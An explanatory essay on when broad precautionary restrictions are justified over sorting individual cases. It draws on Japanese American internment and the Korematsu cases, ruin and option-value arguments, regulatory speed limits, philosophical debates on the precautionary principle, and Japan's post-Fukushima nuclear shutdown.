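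A naval intelligence officer had already reported that sorting was possible. Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle had studied Japanese in Tokyo for three years and had run naval intelligence in Los Angeles since 1940. In January 1942 Ringle, in *Japanese Question, Report on*, told the Chief of Naval Operations that less than 3% of Japanese Americans, or about 3,500 people, would act as saboteurs or agents. The most dangerous of them were already in custody or belonged to organisations whose members the Navy or the FBI largely knew. He proposed that boards from military intelligence, naval intelligence and the Justice Department review individual cases. (The copy in the Navy Department Library's *Ringle Report on Japanese Internment* gives 300 instead of 3,500, but only the larger number is close to 3% of the 127,000 people he was describing.)

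On Ringle's figures, restricting everyone would affect about 35 harmless people for each dangerous one, close to the ratio for gloves in the emergency department. But an unnecessary restriction could mean losing a home, a business and years of freedom, rather than just wearing a pair of gloves. The true ratio would have been even higher if the most dangerous people were already in custody.

Ringle's estimate was an experienced officer's opinion, and he showed no calculation behind it. He also sorted some people by group, though he used a much narrower proxy than ancestry. He wanted the government to treat the Kibei, American-born citizens who had spent their formative years in Japan, as enemy aliens and to detain many of them. He put their number at 600 to 700 in the Los Angeles area and at least as many elsewhere in Southern California.

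According to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Kenneth Ringle*, officials largely ignored the report. Ringle and two allies later proposed that second-generation Japanese Americans supervise their elders as an alternative to mass removal, but DeWitt refused to meet them. DeWitt had at first been reluctant to detain citizens, objecting in December 1941 that "An American citizen, after all, is an American citizen" (quoted by the history site What It Means to Be American). But when he recommended removal, he told the Secretary of War that "The Japanese race is an enemy race" (quoted by the legal writer Marc Iyeki).

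President Roosevelt authorised the removal on 19 February 1942, three and a half weeks after Ringle's report. DeWitt imposed a curfew in March and began ordering people to leave, one district at a time. Gordon Hirabayashi, a young citizen in Seattle, disobeyed both orders, reported himself to the FBI and went to prison. Fred Korematsu, a citizen whose loyalty nobody disputed, stayed in San Leandro, California, and was also convicted.

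When Hirabayashi's case reached the Supreme Court in 1943, government lawyers argued that the group included dangerous people "who could not readily be singled out". They conceded that the record contained no full account of the facts behind the orders. The justices unanimously upheld the curfew, deferring to what they took to be a military judgement about urgency.

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), a divided Supreme Court extended this reasoning to exclusion. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that most members of the group were undoubtedly loyal, but that the court could not reject the military's finding that it was impossible to separate the loyal from the disloyal immediately. He cited the later refusal of about 5,000 citizens to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States as evidence that some had been disloyal. But they refused after the government had forced them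 from their homes, and Ringle had warned that mass internment would alienate thousands of otherwise loyal people. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of how many were disloyal in early 1942.

The justices did not know that DeWitt had originally given a different reason. In April 1943, while the Supreme Court was considering Hirabayashi's case, he sent the War Department a printed report explaining why he had ordered the removal, as Judge Mary Schroeder (1987) later recounted in *Hirabayashi v. United States*. DeWitt wrote that nobody could safely separate the loyal from the disloyal, and that the problem was "not that there was insufficient time". The exclusion would continue for the rest of the war.

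War Department officials were alarmed and suggested some 55 changes. DeWitt resisted, then gave in. The revision removed the sentence about time and the statement that exclusion would last for the whole war, and replaced them with the claim that the loyalties of Japanese Americans "were unknown, and time was of the essence." An officer certified that he had watched the original drafts and proofs burn. Edward Ennis, a Justice Department lawyer working on the government's brief, had asked for the report and received only a few selected pages.

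The two versions give different reasons for not sorting. According to the original, no test could ever work, so the restriction had to last as long as the war. According to the revision, a test would have taken too long, which justifies restricting people only until someone can hear their cases. The revision was also easier to defend in court, because judges defer to generals about military emergencies but routinely decide disputed facts about individuals.

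In 1982 the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the only known surviving copy of the original. Korematsu and Hirabayashi asked federal courts to erase their convictions. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1984), Judge Marilyn Patel observed that the government had taken a position "tantamount to a confession of error" without admitting any particular error. She vacated Korematsu's conviction, finding substantial support for the claim that the government had deliberately withheld relevant information from the courts and misled them.

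In Hirabayashi's case, Judge Donald Voorhees found in 1986 that the Supreme Court had deferred to a judgement about urgency that DeWitt never made, and that the government had doctored the documents to suggest he had made it. Voorhees vacated only the exclusion conviction, but on appeal Schroeder and two other judges upheld his findings and vacated the curfew conviction too. By then even the government agreed that DeWitt had acted on racist views and not because time was short, but it argued that the Supreme Court should have realised this in 1943.

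These findings show that the man who gave the orders did not believe the reason the courts relied on. They do not show how accurate loyalty hearings would have been. But Voorhees noted that the authorities could have cleared tens of thousands of people, including babies, schoolchildren and the infirm, with very little effort. Even if hearings for working-age adults had been useless, the Army had no need to restrict everyone.

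### Checking the claim

One way to test a claim that sorting is impossible is to ask who is making it and whether anyone else can examine the evidence. CDC based universal precautions on published figures that any hospital could examine, and it disclosed how good the HIV test was. DeWitt wrote his explanation after issuing the orders, and nobody cross-examined him. Justice Robert Jackson complained in his *Korematsu* dissent that the court had only the general's unsworn, self-serving statement, and he expected the same problem whenever courts review military orders. An interest in the outcome does not make a claim false, and Ringle, who had encouraged Japanese American leaders for years, was hardly neutral. But the disagreement between two officers with access to intelligence was a reason to look further, and the government never told the justices about it.

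It also matters whether anyone has tried to sort. In his *Korematsu* dissent, Justice Frank Murphy pointed out that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian aliens within six months of the outbreak of war. They freed about 64,000 from any special restriction and interned about 2,000. Hearings on that scale were therefore feasible, though the tribunals may not have judged correctly. But when a German invasion seemed likely in 1940, Britain interned many thousands of the people its tribunals had cleared.

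If the authorities sort one group, they need to explain why they cannot sort a similar one. Ringle cited figures of 60,905 Italian and 26,255 German aliens in the eight western states, compared with 48,697 Japanese. DeWitt's curfew covered the German and Italian aliens but not American citizens of German or Italian descent. Murphy noted that the government had used investigations and hearings for people of those ancestries. In Hawaii, which Japan had attacked, the Army interned only a small fraction of the Japanese American population.

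The government argued that religion and education made disloyalty more likely among Japanese Americans. Even if that had been true, a higher rate of disloyalty would not explain why hearings that could identify a disloyal Italian would have failed to identify a disloyal Japanese American, though it could have been a reason to restrict everyone in the group.

Finally, one can check a claimed lack of time against how long the authorities took to act. The first exclusion order came three and a half months after Pearl Harbor, and the order for Hirabayashi's district came after five months. By Murphy's count, nearly eleven months passed before the last people were removed. The authorities could have heard a great many cases in that time, starting with anyone they specifically suspected.

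A lack of time should also stop being a reason not to sort people once enough time has passed. The Supreme Court upheld Korematsu's conviction in December 1944, three years into the war, but held only that the order had been valid when DeWitt made it. On the same day, in *Ex parte Endo*, it ruled that the government could not detain a citizen whom it conceded was loyal, so by then the government had managed to sort at least one person. According to *Internment of Japanese Americans*, an archived encyclopedia article, the authorities rescinded the exclusion orders the day before the rulings became public.

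These checks are easier to apply in hindsight, and some need documents that a government may hide. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided". Linder (2019), in *U.S. v Korematsu*, notes that Roberts wrote this in an opinion upholding a ban that kept most residents of seven countries from entering the United States. His condemnation of *Korematsu* did not settle how closely judges should examine later claims about security.

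### What safe people are owed

Even if a claim passes all these checks and sorting really is impossible, a broad restriction on people will burden many who have done nothing wrong. Philosophers disagree about when that is acceptable.

In a later book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Schauer defends some judgements of this kind, arguing that even supposedly individual judgements depend on generalisations. Ringle wanted to detain members of the Black Dragon Society, a Japanese nationalist organisation, though some may have been harmless. A board that looked at a man's memberships, travel and letters would still have been inferring his intentions from what people like him tend to do. On this view, an individual hearing still generalises but is better because it uses more and better evidence. If a hearing would add nothing useful, it is hard to see what is wrong with judging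 him by his group.

The usual reply is that people are entitled to be judged by their own conduct. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in *Hirabayashi* that "guilt is personal" and that detention for ancestry differs from detention for reasonable cause. He still voted to uphold the conviction, reasoning that treating people as a group temporarily may be the only practical option when the danger is great and time is short. One way to reconcile these positions is to separate punishment from prevention. Quarantining a traveller does not blame them for anything, so the principle that guilt is personal does not rule it out.

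Prevention can still be unfair. A loyal Japanese American could do nothing to avoid the restriction because it was based on ancestry, which no one can change, rather than on something like membership in the Black Dragon Society, which a person can leave. The burden was also badly distributed. Black wrote that hardships are part of war and that all citizens feel them, but this one fell on a single group for the supposed benefit of everyone.

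A speed limit is easier to justify to the people it slows down, because it also protects them from other drivers. Nearly everyone is sometimes the driver and sometimes the person at risk, so most people could agree to the limit without knowing which they would be on a given day. The officials who excluded Japanese Americans knew that the order would never apply to them, so they had little reason to weigh carefully the harm it would do.

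I find no good argument here for an absolute ban on restricting people by group. Such a ban would forbid holding a ship's passengers for a few days after one of them developed plague. But the passengers are held only briefly, and their shared exposure is a cause of the danger, whereas the people confined for their ancestry were held for years, and ancestry was at best a weak proxy for disloyalty.

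Safe people caught by a justified restriction have a strong claim to a hearing. If there is no time for one beforehand, the authorities can restrict people first and hear their cases afterwards, so that nobody dangerous goes unrestricted in the meantime. Even when missing a dangerous person would be so harmful that no realistic hearing could justify releasing anyone, a hearing can still correct mistakes about who belongs to the restricted group and identify people for whom the restriction is unusually harsh.

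Safe people who are restricted also have a claim to compensation, since the public benefits from restricting them. A duty to pay gives officials a reason to estimate the burden before they impose it. If the public would refuse to compensate safe people in full, that casts doubt on the claim that their burden is comparatively small. The authorities would have to pay dangerous people as well, because by assumption they cannot tell who is dangerous. Compensation also comes too late for some people. In 1988 Congress approved $20,000 for each surviving Japanese American internee, more than 40 years after the camps closed, and many internees had died by then.

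When the original reason for a restriction no longer holds, a time limit means the authorities must give a current reason for renewing it. Without a limit, the people under restriction have to challenge it, often without access to the evidence. Hirabayashi needed a document that the War Department had tried to destroy, and nearly 45 years passed between his conviction and the ruling that cleared him.

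## Why does irreversible harm strengthen the case for a broad restriction?

The cost formulas fail for a loss that ends everything. They also treat each decision as final, which can be a mistake with any irreversible harm. If an authority can lift a restriction but can't undo the harm, restricting first keeps both choices open, while permitting first may not. This argument also applies to many far smaller dangers.

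### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that small risks of ruin are much worse than they look because people take them repeatedly. Their examples of this irreversible harm are a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the game, and a species that goes extinct.

Suppose a society does something that has a 1% chance of ruining it. It will probably survive, and the next 1% risk will look just as reasonable as the last. Its chance of surviving 100 such risks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. Taleb and colleagues use a risk of one in ten thousand, and at that level ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 repetitions.

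Averaging gains and losses obscures the problem of irreversible harm. If 100 companies each take a 1% risk of bankruptcy once, about one goes bankrupt, and the profits of the other 99 may easily cover its losses. If one society takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times and is ruined, nobody can cover its loss.

Authorities also have to sort cases repeatedly. Suppose one dangerous case turns up each year and a single miss means ruin. If a test catches 95% of dangerous cases, a miss is more likely than not within 14 years. At 99.1% sensitivity, the break-even in the 1,000-case example, reaching that point takes 77 years. A broad restriction has the same weakness if people evade it, so it helps only to the extent that fewer dangerous cases get past it than past the test.

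Repeated exposure to a risk of ruin makes ruin nearly certain only if the exposures continue and the risk from each one does not shrink fast enough. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin never exceeds about 2%. Taleb and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, but the arithmetic of repeated exposure does not depend on that assumption.

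They limit their argument to harm that can spread through a whole system. For harm that stays local, even if it is severe, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They treat small amounts of nuclear energy as a local risk because scientists have studied the risks extensively and an accident would not destroy the world. They treat genetically modified crops as a risk to the whole system because the plants can spread and cross with wild relatives, and because so many people eat them.

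Taleb and colleagues' treatment of the crops is less convincing. The fact that a plant can spread everywhere does not show that it would do ruinous harm. They would answer that evidence of ruin always comes too late to be useful. This is true of direct evidence, but researchers can still look for a mechanism that could cause the harm, and a restriction is much easier to defend when they have found one.

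Neither infected blood in a hospital nor sabotage on the West Coast threatened ruin in this sense. Most broad precautions therefore need a justification other than irreversibility.

### The value of waiting

When sewage flows into a lake, algae multiply and the trout decline. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, explain that stopping the sewage may not bring the trout back, because nutrients stay in the lake and recycle through the algae, and a less desirable fish may have taken the trout's place. An authority can lift its controls on the pollution if it learns that the lake was never in danger, but it may be unable to repair the damage if it allows the pollution and then learns that the lake was close to a threshold.

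Option value is what an authority gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and worth +10, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and worth −80. The authority can permit it now or wait one period. Waiting reduces the value of a safe technology by 1, because its benefits arrive later.

| Policy | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
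|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | +10 | −80 | +1 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | +9 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then permit | +9 | −80 | +0.1 |
| Never permit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, banning it permanently is worse than permitting it now. The loss from restricting a safe technology is 10 and the loss from permitting a dangerous one is 80, so a permanent ban is better only if the chance of danger exceeds one in nine. But a temporary ban that reveals whether the technology is dangerous is worth eight times as much as permitting it now. The same numbers apply to a class of technologies if each has a 10% chance of being dangerous and nobody can tell which ones are. In that case, the authorities need to use the waiting period to find a way to separate the dangerous ones from the safe ones.

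A restriction during which nothing is learned is worse than no restriction here, because it delays the benefits without reducing the risk. But waiting is better than permitting now if it has more than about an 11% chance of revealing whether the case is safe or dangerous. If the answer is sure to emerge eventually, and each period of delay loses another unit of value, it is worth waiting up to eight periods.

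The advantage of waiting depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose authorities could permit the technology now, learn the truth one period later, and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. If withdrawing it kept the loss below 9 instead of 80, permitting it now would be better than waiting.

Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, in early works such as Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, restates Arrow and Fisher's model as a choice about wild land that a planner can develop now or later but can never restore. If the planner expects to learn more about the land's value, developing it now must bring an extra benefit that exceeds the expected loss, discounted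 for time, in the cases where the planner would later want to reverse the decision. In the example above, permitting now avoids an average loss of 0.9 from delay, but gives up the chance to avoid an expected loss of 8.

This argument does not assume risk aversion, because the calculations use expected values. There is also some evidence that people reason this way. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports strong support for Henry's prediction that people will take a less irreversible position today if they expect better information before their later choices.

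The argument for waiting until we know more is easy to misuse, because it sounds sensible even when nobody is going to learn more. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Graham-Tomasi adds that information affects the first decision only if it could show that decision to be wrong. Someone who would keep a technology banned whatever the studies found cannot cite the studies as a reason for waiting. A defender of a temporary restriction should be able to say who will find out what while it lasts, and which findings would end it.

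### When expecting to learn is a reason for less caution

In the example, authorities either permit the technology or don't. Many restrictions instead limit how much of something people may use. With such limits, the prospect of learning can be a reason to use more of it now.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model a society that consumes a good over two periods. The good may be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has accumulated by the end. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic the good is. They ask whether the society should consume less in the first period than it would if it expected to learn nothing.

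Better information has two opposing effects. It lets the society choose its later consumption more efficiently, so the society expects to be better off and has less reason to hold back now. But it also makes the society's later exposure to the risk vary more, depending on what the scientists find, and a society that prepares for uncertainty will hold back more.

Which effect is stronger depends on how the society values different levels of consumption, described by a utility function v. Its risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much it dislikes risk. Its prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how much it saves when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues find that better information justifies lower consumption now only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. Even then, they can guarantee the result only for certain utility functions or kinds of risk, such as small risks.

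For a common family of utility functions, in which v is proportional to x¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ), the condition is that γ is no more than 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so they don't settle the direction of the effect. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, better information reduced first-period consumption from 10 to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when the society also could not remove the toxic stock it had already built up. With γ at 2 and a stock that could be removed, better information increased consumption.

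Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so expecting to learn may justify caution even when the condition fails. They consider the real exceptions unusual and probably unimportant in practice. A related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, identifies one exception as a low willingness to shift consumption between periods. In the family of functions above, that willingness is 1/γ, so it is low when γ is high. Both sides therefore accept that the argument for caution can fail when γ is high, but they disagree about how often this happens.

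Narain and colleagues accept the original result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry for all-or-nothing choices. The option-value argument is therefore strongest when authorities are considering one irreversible step, such as releasing an organism into the wild. It is a weaker guide to how tightly they should limit a pollutant that builds up over decades.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

In the example, information about the technology arrives during the wait, whatever the authorities do. Fisher and Hanemann assume the same about their lake. But some dangers become apparent only when people use the technology, and in those cases a complete ban prevents the learning that was supposed to justify it.

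A small trial may help when waiting would teach nothing. Suppose a trial at one-twentieth of full scale would show after one period whether the technology is dangerous and, if it is, would do one-twentieth of the damage, or 4 units. The trial is then worth 8.1 − 0.4 = 7.7, ignoring any benefit from the trial itself, which is nearly as much as learning by waiting. But the trial's effects must be small as well as its size. If the danger is an organism that multiplies, a small release may do the full 80 units of damage, in which case the trial is worth only 0.1, the same as waiting and learning nothing.

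In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how to regulate a technology when people learn about it both by using it and by waiting. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and cannot scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. Scaling up and waiting both produce information, but scaling up risks irreversible harm and waiting delays any benefits. The two kinds of information can interact, since some side effects may appear only after a technology has been widely used for a long time.

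The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to expand than society would want, which may be because it bears only part of the harm or collects an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm has learned or how eager it is. It could use taxes, subsidies, limits or any combination of them, and it wants the policy with the best worst-case outcome across everything the firm might have learned and however eager it might be.

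Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the project itself with only its own information, and forbids the firm from going faster. Below the limit, the firm pays nothing and does as it likes. The regulator adjusts the limit as new information arrives from use or the passage of time.

Their first theorem states that no policy has a better worst case than the speed limit. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy can do better than the regulator running the project itself. The speed limit never does worse than the regulator would. A firm that goes at the limit does what the regulator would have done. If it goes slower, it must have a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to see more evidence before taking an irreversible step. Because the firm is keener than society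 to proceed, society would also want it to slow down for any reason that makes it do so.

A tax would let a firm with a very valuable project pay and carry on, but the right tax depends on things the regulator does not know, such as how much of the losses each firm would bear. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of danger in the two-period example from 10% to 20%, so that permitting the technology is now worth −8 to society. A firm that keeps all the gains but bears only a quarter of the losses expects to make 4 from going ahead, so a tax of 5 stops it. A firm that bears only a tenth of the losses expects to make 6.4, so it pays the tax and goes ahead. A cap would stop both firms. So would a large enough tax, but it would then have the same effect as a cap.

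Taxing the firm below the limit creates the opposite problem. If the firm shares society's preferences, the tax may slow a project the regulator wants to expand. Other policies can do as well as the speed limit in the worst case, but according to Koh and Sanguanmoo, they must include the same cap and must not, on balance, penalise the firm for reaching it.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point at which some replacement would do at least as well in every possible case and better in some. If there are finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that has the best worst-case outcome when both the firm's knowledge and its preferences are uncertain. Time consistency matters because a firm that expects the regulator to abandon a rule may change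 its plans to influence what replaces it.

These strong results depend on a capable regulator. It must know how much the technology would help or harm society at each scale, agree with the firm about the initial odds, and be able to observe the scale and enforce the limit. The model has only one firm, so no rival can move abroad to escape the cap. The firm must also be at least as keen to expand as society is. If fear of lawsuits makes it too cautious, a cap won't make it expand faster. A policy with the best worst case may also do less well on average than a tax designed for a firm the regulator understands.

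The theorems also don't determine how tight the limit should be. The cap works like a broad precaution because it applies whether the technology turns out to be safe or dangerous. It amounts to a ban only if the regulator itself would choose a scale of zero. When using the technology a little is safe and informative, the regulator would normally choose a scale above zero.

Waiting can also be worthwhile if people use the time to make the technology less dangerous, even if they learn nothing about whether it is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their results to this case by letting a bad technology become good at some rate, which may be slower at larger scales. In the two-period example, waiting beats permitting the technology now if engineers can use the delay to reduce the possible loss from 80 to below 71. The conclusion that a restriction must produce information to be worthwhile therefore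 holds only when the danger stays the same.

### When the restriction is irreversible too

Lifting a restriction often doesn't recover what was lost under it, but the argument for waiting depends on recovering nearly all of it. People with rare skills may leave for other work, patients may die before a drug reaches them, and an opportunity may pass. The Japanese Americans whom the Army removed from the West Coast could not get back the years they lost.

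Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in one sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Calling a harm irreversible therefore can't settle which policy is better. That depends on how much would be lost under each policy if it turned out to be a mistake, and how much of that loss the authorities could still avoid once they knew.

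Economists have found that irreversible precautions can reverse the usual advice. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, concludes that the chance of irreversibility can justify a smaller or a larger initial investment in a policy, depending on whether it might become impossible to reduce or to increase that investment later. If both might become impossible, the effect could go either way. Gollier and colleagues discuss Charles Kolstad's model of a society that cannot later relax its controls on emissions. In that model, the prospect of learning no longer justifies stricter controls now.

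The two-period example can include these losses. Suppose waiting creates some chance that the technology's benefits disappear for good, because the people who could build it have left or the moment for using it has passed. If the truth is sure to emerge, permitting now is better only if that chance exceeds about 88%. But if there is only a one in four chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 2.1 before counting the risk of losing the benefits, and a 52% risk is enough to make permitting now the better choice. The calculation is the same if the benefits disappear because officials never lift the restriction, even after the technology has proved safe.

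Deaths caused by delay are as final as deaths caused by the technology, so they should count equally. In the example, counting them increases the loss from waiting. If that loss is 9 instead of 1 when the technology is safe, waiting is worth only 0.9 even if we are certain to learn whether the technology is safe, which is slightly less than permitting it now. Anyone who defends a delay by assuming that it does almost no harm should first check the size of this loss, particularly when the technology is a medicine.

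The choice is hardest when the technology would protect people from another disaster. Suppose a separate disaster, which would cause a loss of 80, might strike during the waiting period, and only a safe version of the technology already in use could prevent it. Waiting stops being the better choice when the chance of that disaster reaches about 10%, roughly the same as the chance that the technology is dangerous. If both disasters would mean ruin, officials cannot decide by a rule of always avoiding ruin and have to compare the probabilities. Risk also accumulates while a society goes without protection. If a society faces a 1% risk of a ruinous plague every year until it permits a vaccine, it has only a 37% chance of surviving a century of delay.

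## Does the argument justify restricting everything?

Defenders of a broad precaution compare the loss from missing a dangerous case with the loss from restricting safe ones. If a miss could be bad enough, this comparison seems to justify any restriction against any suspicion. A method that justifies every restriction is useless for choosing between policies, so defenders have to explain which restrictions their argument does not justify.

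### When the possible loss has no limit

In the 1,000-case example, restricting a case is better than permitting it if the chance of danger is above about one in 10,000. If a miss did a billion units of damage instead of 10,000, a chance of one in a billion would be enough. The threshold c/(c + L) approaches zero as L grows, so any nonzero chance of danger justifies restriction if L is large enough.

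A larger L also justifies harsher restrictions. If a fraction p of cases is dangerous, restricting all cases is better than permitting all of them as long as each safe case loses less than pL/(1 − p). When p is 1%, this limit is about 101 units for an L of 10,000 and about 10 million for an L of a billion. Testing does not avoid the problem, because the sensitivity a test needs to break even rises towards 100% as L grows.

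The results look worst when the danger is human extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so a government could accept nearly 8,000 deaths to remove it. If the government also counted everyone who might otherwise be born, it could accept far more. Anyone who wanted a restriction could justify it by describing a bigger disaster.

One reply is that restrictions can cause disasters too. Suppose permitting something leads to a loss of L with probability p. Restricting it has an ordinary cost of c and also leads to a loss of L with probability q. Restricting is better only if

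(p − q)L > c

As L grows, c stops mattering and the answer depends on whether p is larger than q. If p is one in a million and q is two in a million, a larger L makes the restriction look worse. A huge possible loss is therefore a reason to ignore small costs, but it doesn't show which policy is safer. When both probabilities are guesses of about one in a million, we may not know which is larger. If L is infinite, both policies have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses can't show which is better.

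Bigger disasters also tend to be less likely, since more has to go wrong. If a loss ten times as large is less than a tenth as likely, describing a bigger disaster weakens the case for a restriction. But likelihood need not fall that fast, and one severe pandemic can kill more people than many ordinary outbreaks put together.

Many defenders of precaution also ignore risks below some minimum probability, a rule known as the de minimis principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017) notes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that without this rule, precaution might apply to any far-fetched outcome. But a fixed cut-off can miss risks that add up. If the cut-off is one in ten thousand, a society can still ruin itself by repeatedly taking risks just below it. A developer could also split a project with a one-in-5,000 risk into ten stages, each below the cut-off. Regulators can avoid both problems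 by applying the cut-off to the total risk of a course of action, although they may not know how many more such risks people will take.

### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a different objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation until someone shows that an activity is safe. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, for example, a group of scientists, officials and activists placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that such a rule gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A new drug may poison patients, but banning it may leave them to die of their disease, so a rule against any step that might cause harm forbids both allowing the drug and banning it.

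Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. Losses bother them more than missed gains, so a drug's side effects may trouble them more than the cures a ban prevents. They assume nature is benign. They worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less vivid ones, such as heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is, and forget that a regulation can have effects elsewhere.

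This objection defeats a rule against creating any risk, but not a comparison of expected losses, because such a comparison normally favours one option over the others. Sunstein himself accepts that even a low probability of harm can justify regulation. The biases he lists can still distort the comparison by leading people to overestimate p or leave things out of c.

Sunstein later defended two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). The first, based on option value, is that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it. The second is that when a harm could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case, even if they cannot say how likely it is. He argues that people often underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe, and that politicians put off precautions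 whose costs come long before their benefits. Under either principle, regulators still need to weigh the costs and risks of the precaution itself.

### Can strict precaution be consistent?

Martin Peterson, a philosopher, argued in *The Precautionary Principle is Incoherent* (2006) that the principle cannot tell people which action to choose. In the stronger of his two proofs, four conditions that look reasonable separately lead to a contradiction. Boyer-Kassem sets them out:

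- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the safer act is better. This applies only when the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs.** If an act's worse non-fatal results become more likely relative to its better ones, some reduction in its chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for this.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the other is not preferable.
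- **Ordering.** A person can rank all the acts consistently.

A "fatal" outcome here is any outcome bad enough to call for precaution. The conflict is mostly between precaution and trade-offs. If trade-offs are possible, two acts can be equally good even though one has better ordinary results and a higher chance of disaster. But precaution requires the safer act to be better.

One of Boyer-Kassem's three replies is that Peterson's proof requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas people often invoke precaution because they cannot write one. For example, when companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible effect.

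He also objects to the condition about trade-offs. Someone who believes that no ordinary benefit can compensate for a catastrophe will reject that condition from the start, so the contradiction should not surprise them.

His remaining reply is that Peterson's version of precaution compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcomes. Suppose a team repairing a leaking reactor can follow either of two plans. With illustrative numbers, plan A kills the team in five scenarios, each with a 4% chance, and plan B kills them in one scenario with a 10% chance. Peterson's condition favours plan A because 4% is less than 10%, even though plan A is twice as likely to kill the team.

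Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the contradiction still follows from much weaker assumptions. He does not assume dominance or ordering, and his version of precaution covers only acts with a single catastrophic outcome, so there are no other catastrophic outcomes to overlook. Instead of general trade-offs, he assumes only that in at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, the riskier act is acceptable. The two acts need not be equally good, or even comparable. He still needs some description of the possible outcomes, but it can be vague and provisional.

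Stewart's assumption is hard to reject. People accept a small chance of dying under anaesthetic to walk without pain, and few would call that irrational. His result is therefore a serious problem for anyone who thinks a higher chance of catastrophe is never acceptable. That includes anyone who defends a broad restriction and avoids the cost comparison by saying the catastrophe is too terrible to weigh against anything else. The result does not undermine the cost comparison itself, which allows trade-offs and so is already incompatible with Peterson's version of precaution.

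Stewart also considers weighing trade-offs first and applying caution second. An authority would keep every option that has the best expected result on at least one reasonable view of the probabilities and values, then use a more cautious rule to choose among them. Suppose experts in the 1,000-case example put L anywhere from 500 to a million. The authority would keep sorting, which is best if L is below about 1,800, and restricting every case, which is best if L is higher. It would reject permitting everything, which is never best in that range. If it then compared the worst results, it would choose restriction, which loses 990 at most, while sorting could lose about 500,000. If the experts all put L between 500 and 1,000, sorting would be the only option left, so the cautious rule would not affect the choice.

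### Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. This was a broad precaution because it covered safer reactors as well as more dangerous ones. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, and electricity prices rose.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how the price increase affected deaths. They treated the increase as a natural experiment because it resulted from the accident rather than from changes in demand for electricity. They found that higher prices reduced energy use, which increased deaths during very cold weather. This finding is plausible because heating protects people from the cold.

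In a research brief, Neidell and colleagues compare the deaths from the price increase with those from the accident. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation is projected to cause 130 in total. If the price increase had the same effect across the country, it probably killed more people within four years than the accident did. Prices also stayed high after the period they studied. They conclude that the end of nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident.

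That conclusion depends on extrapolating to the whole country. The abstract of the later journal article, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), reports the deaths in cold weather but leaves out the comparison with the accident.

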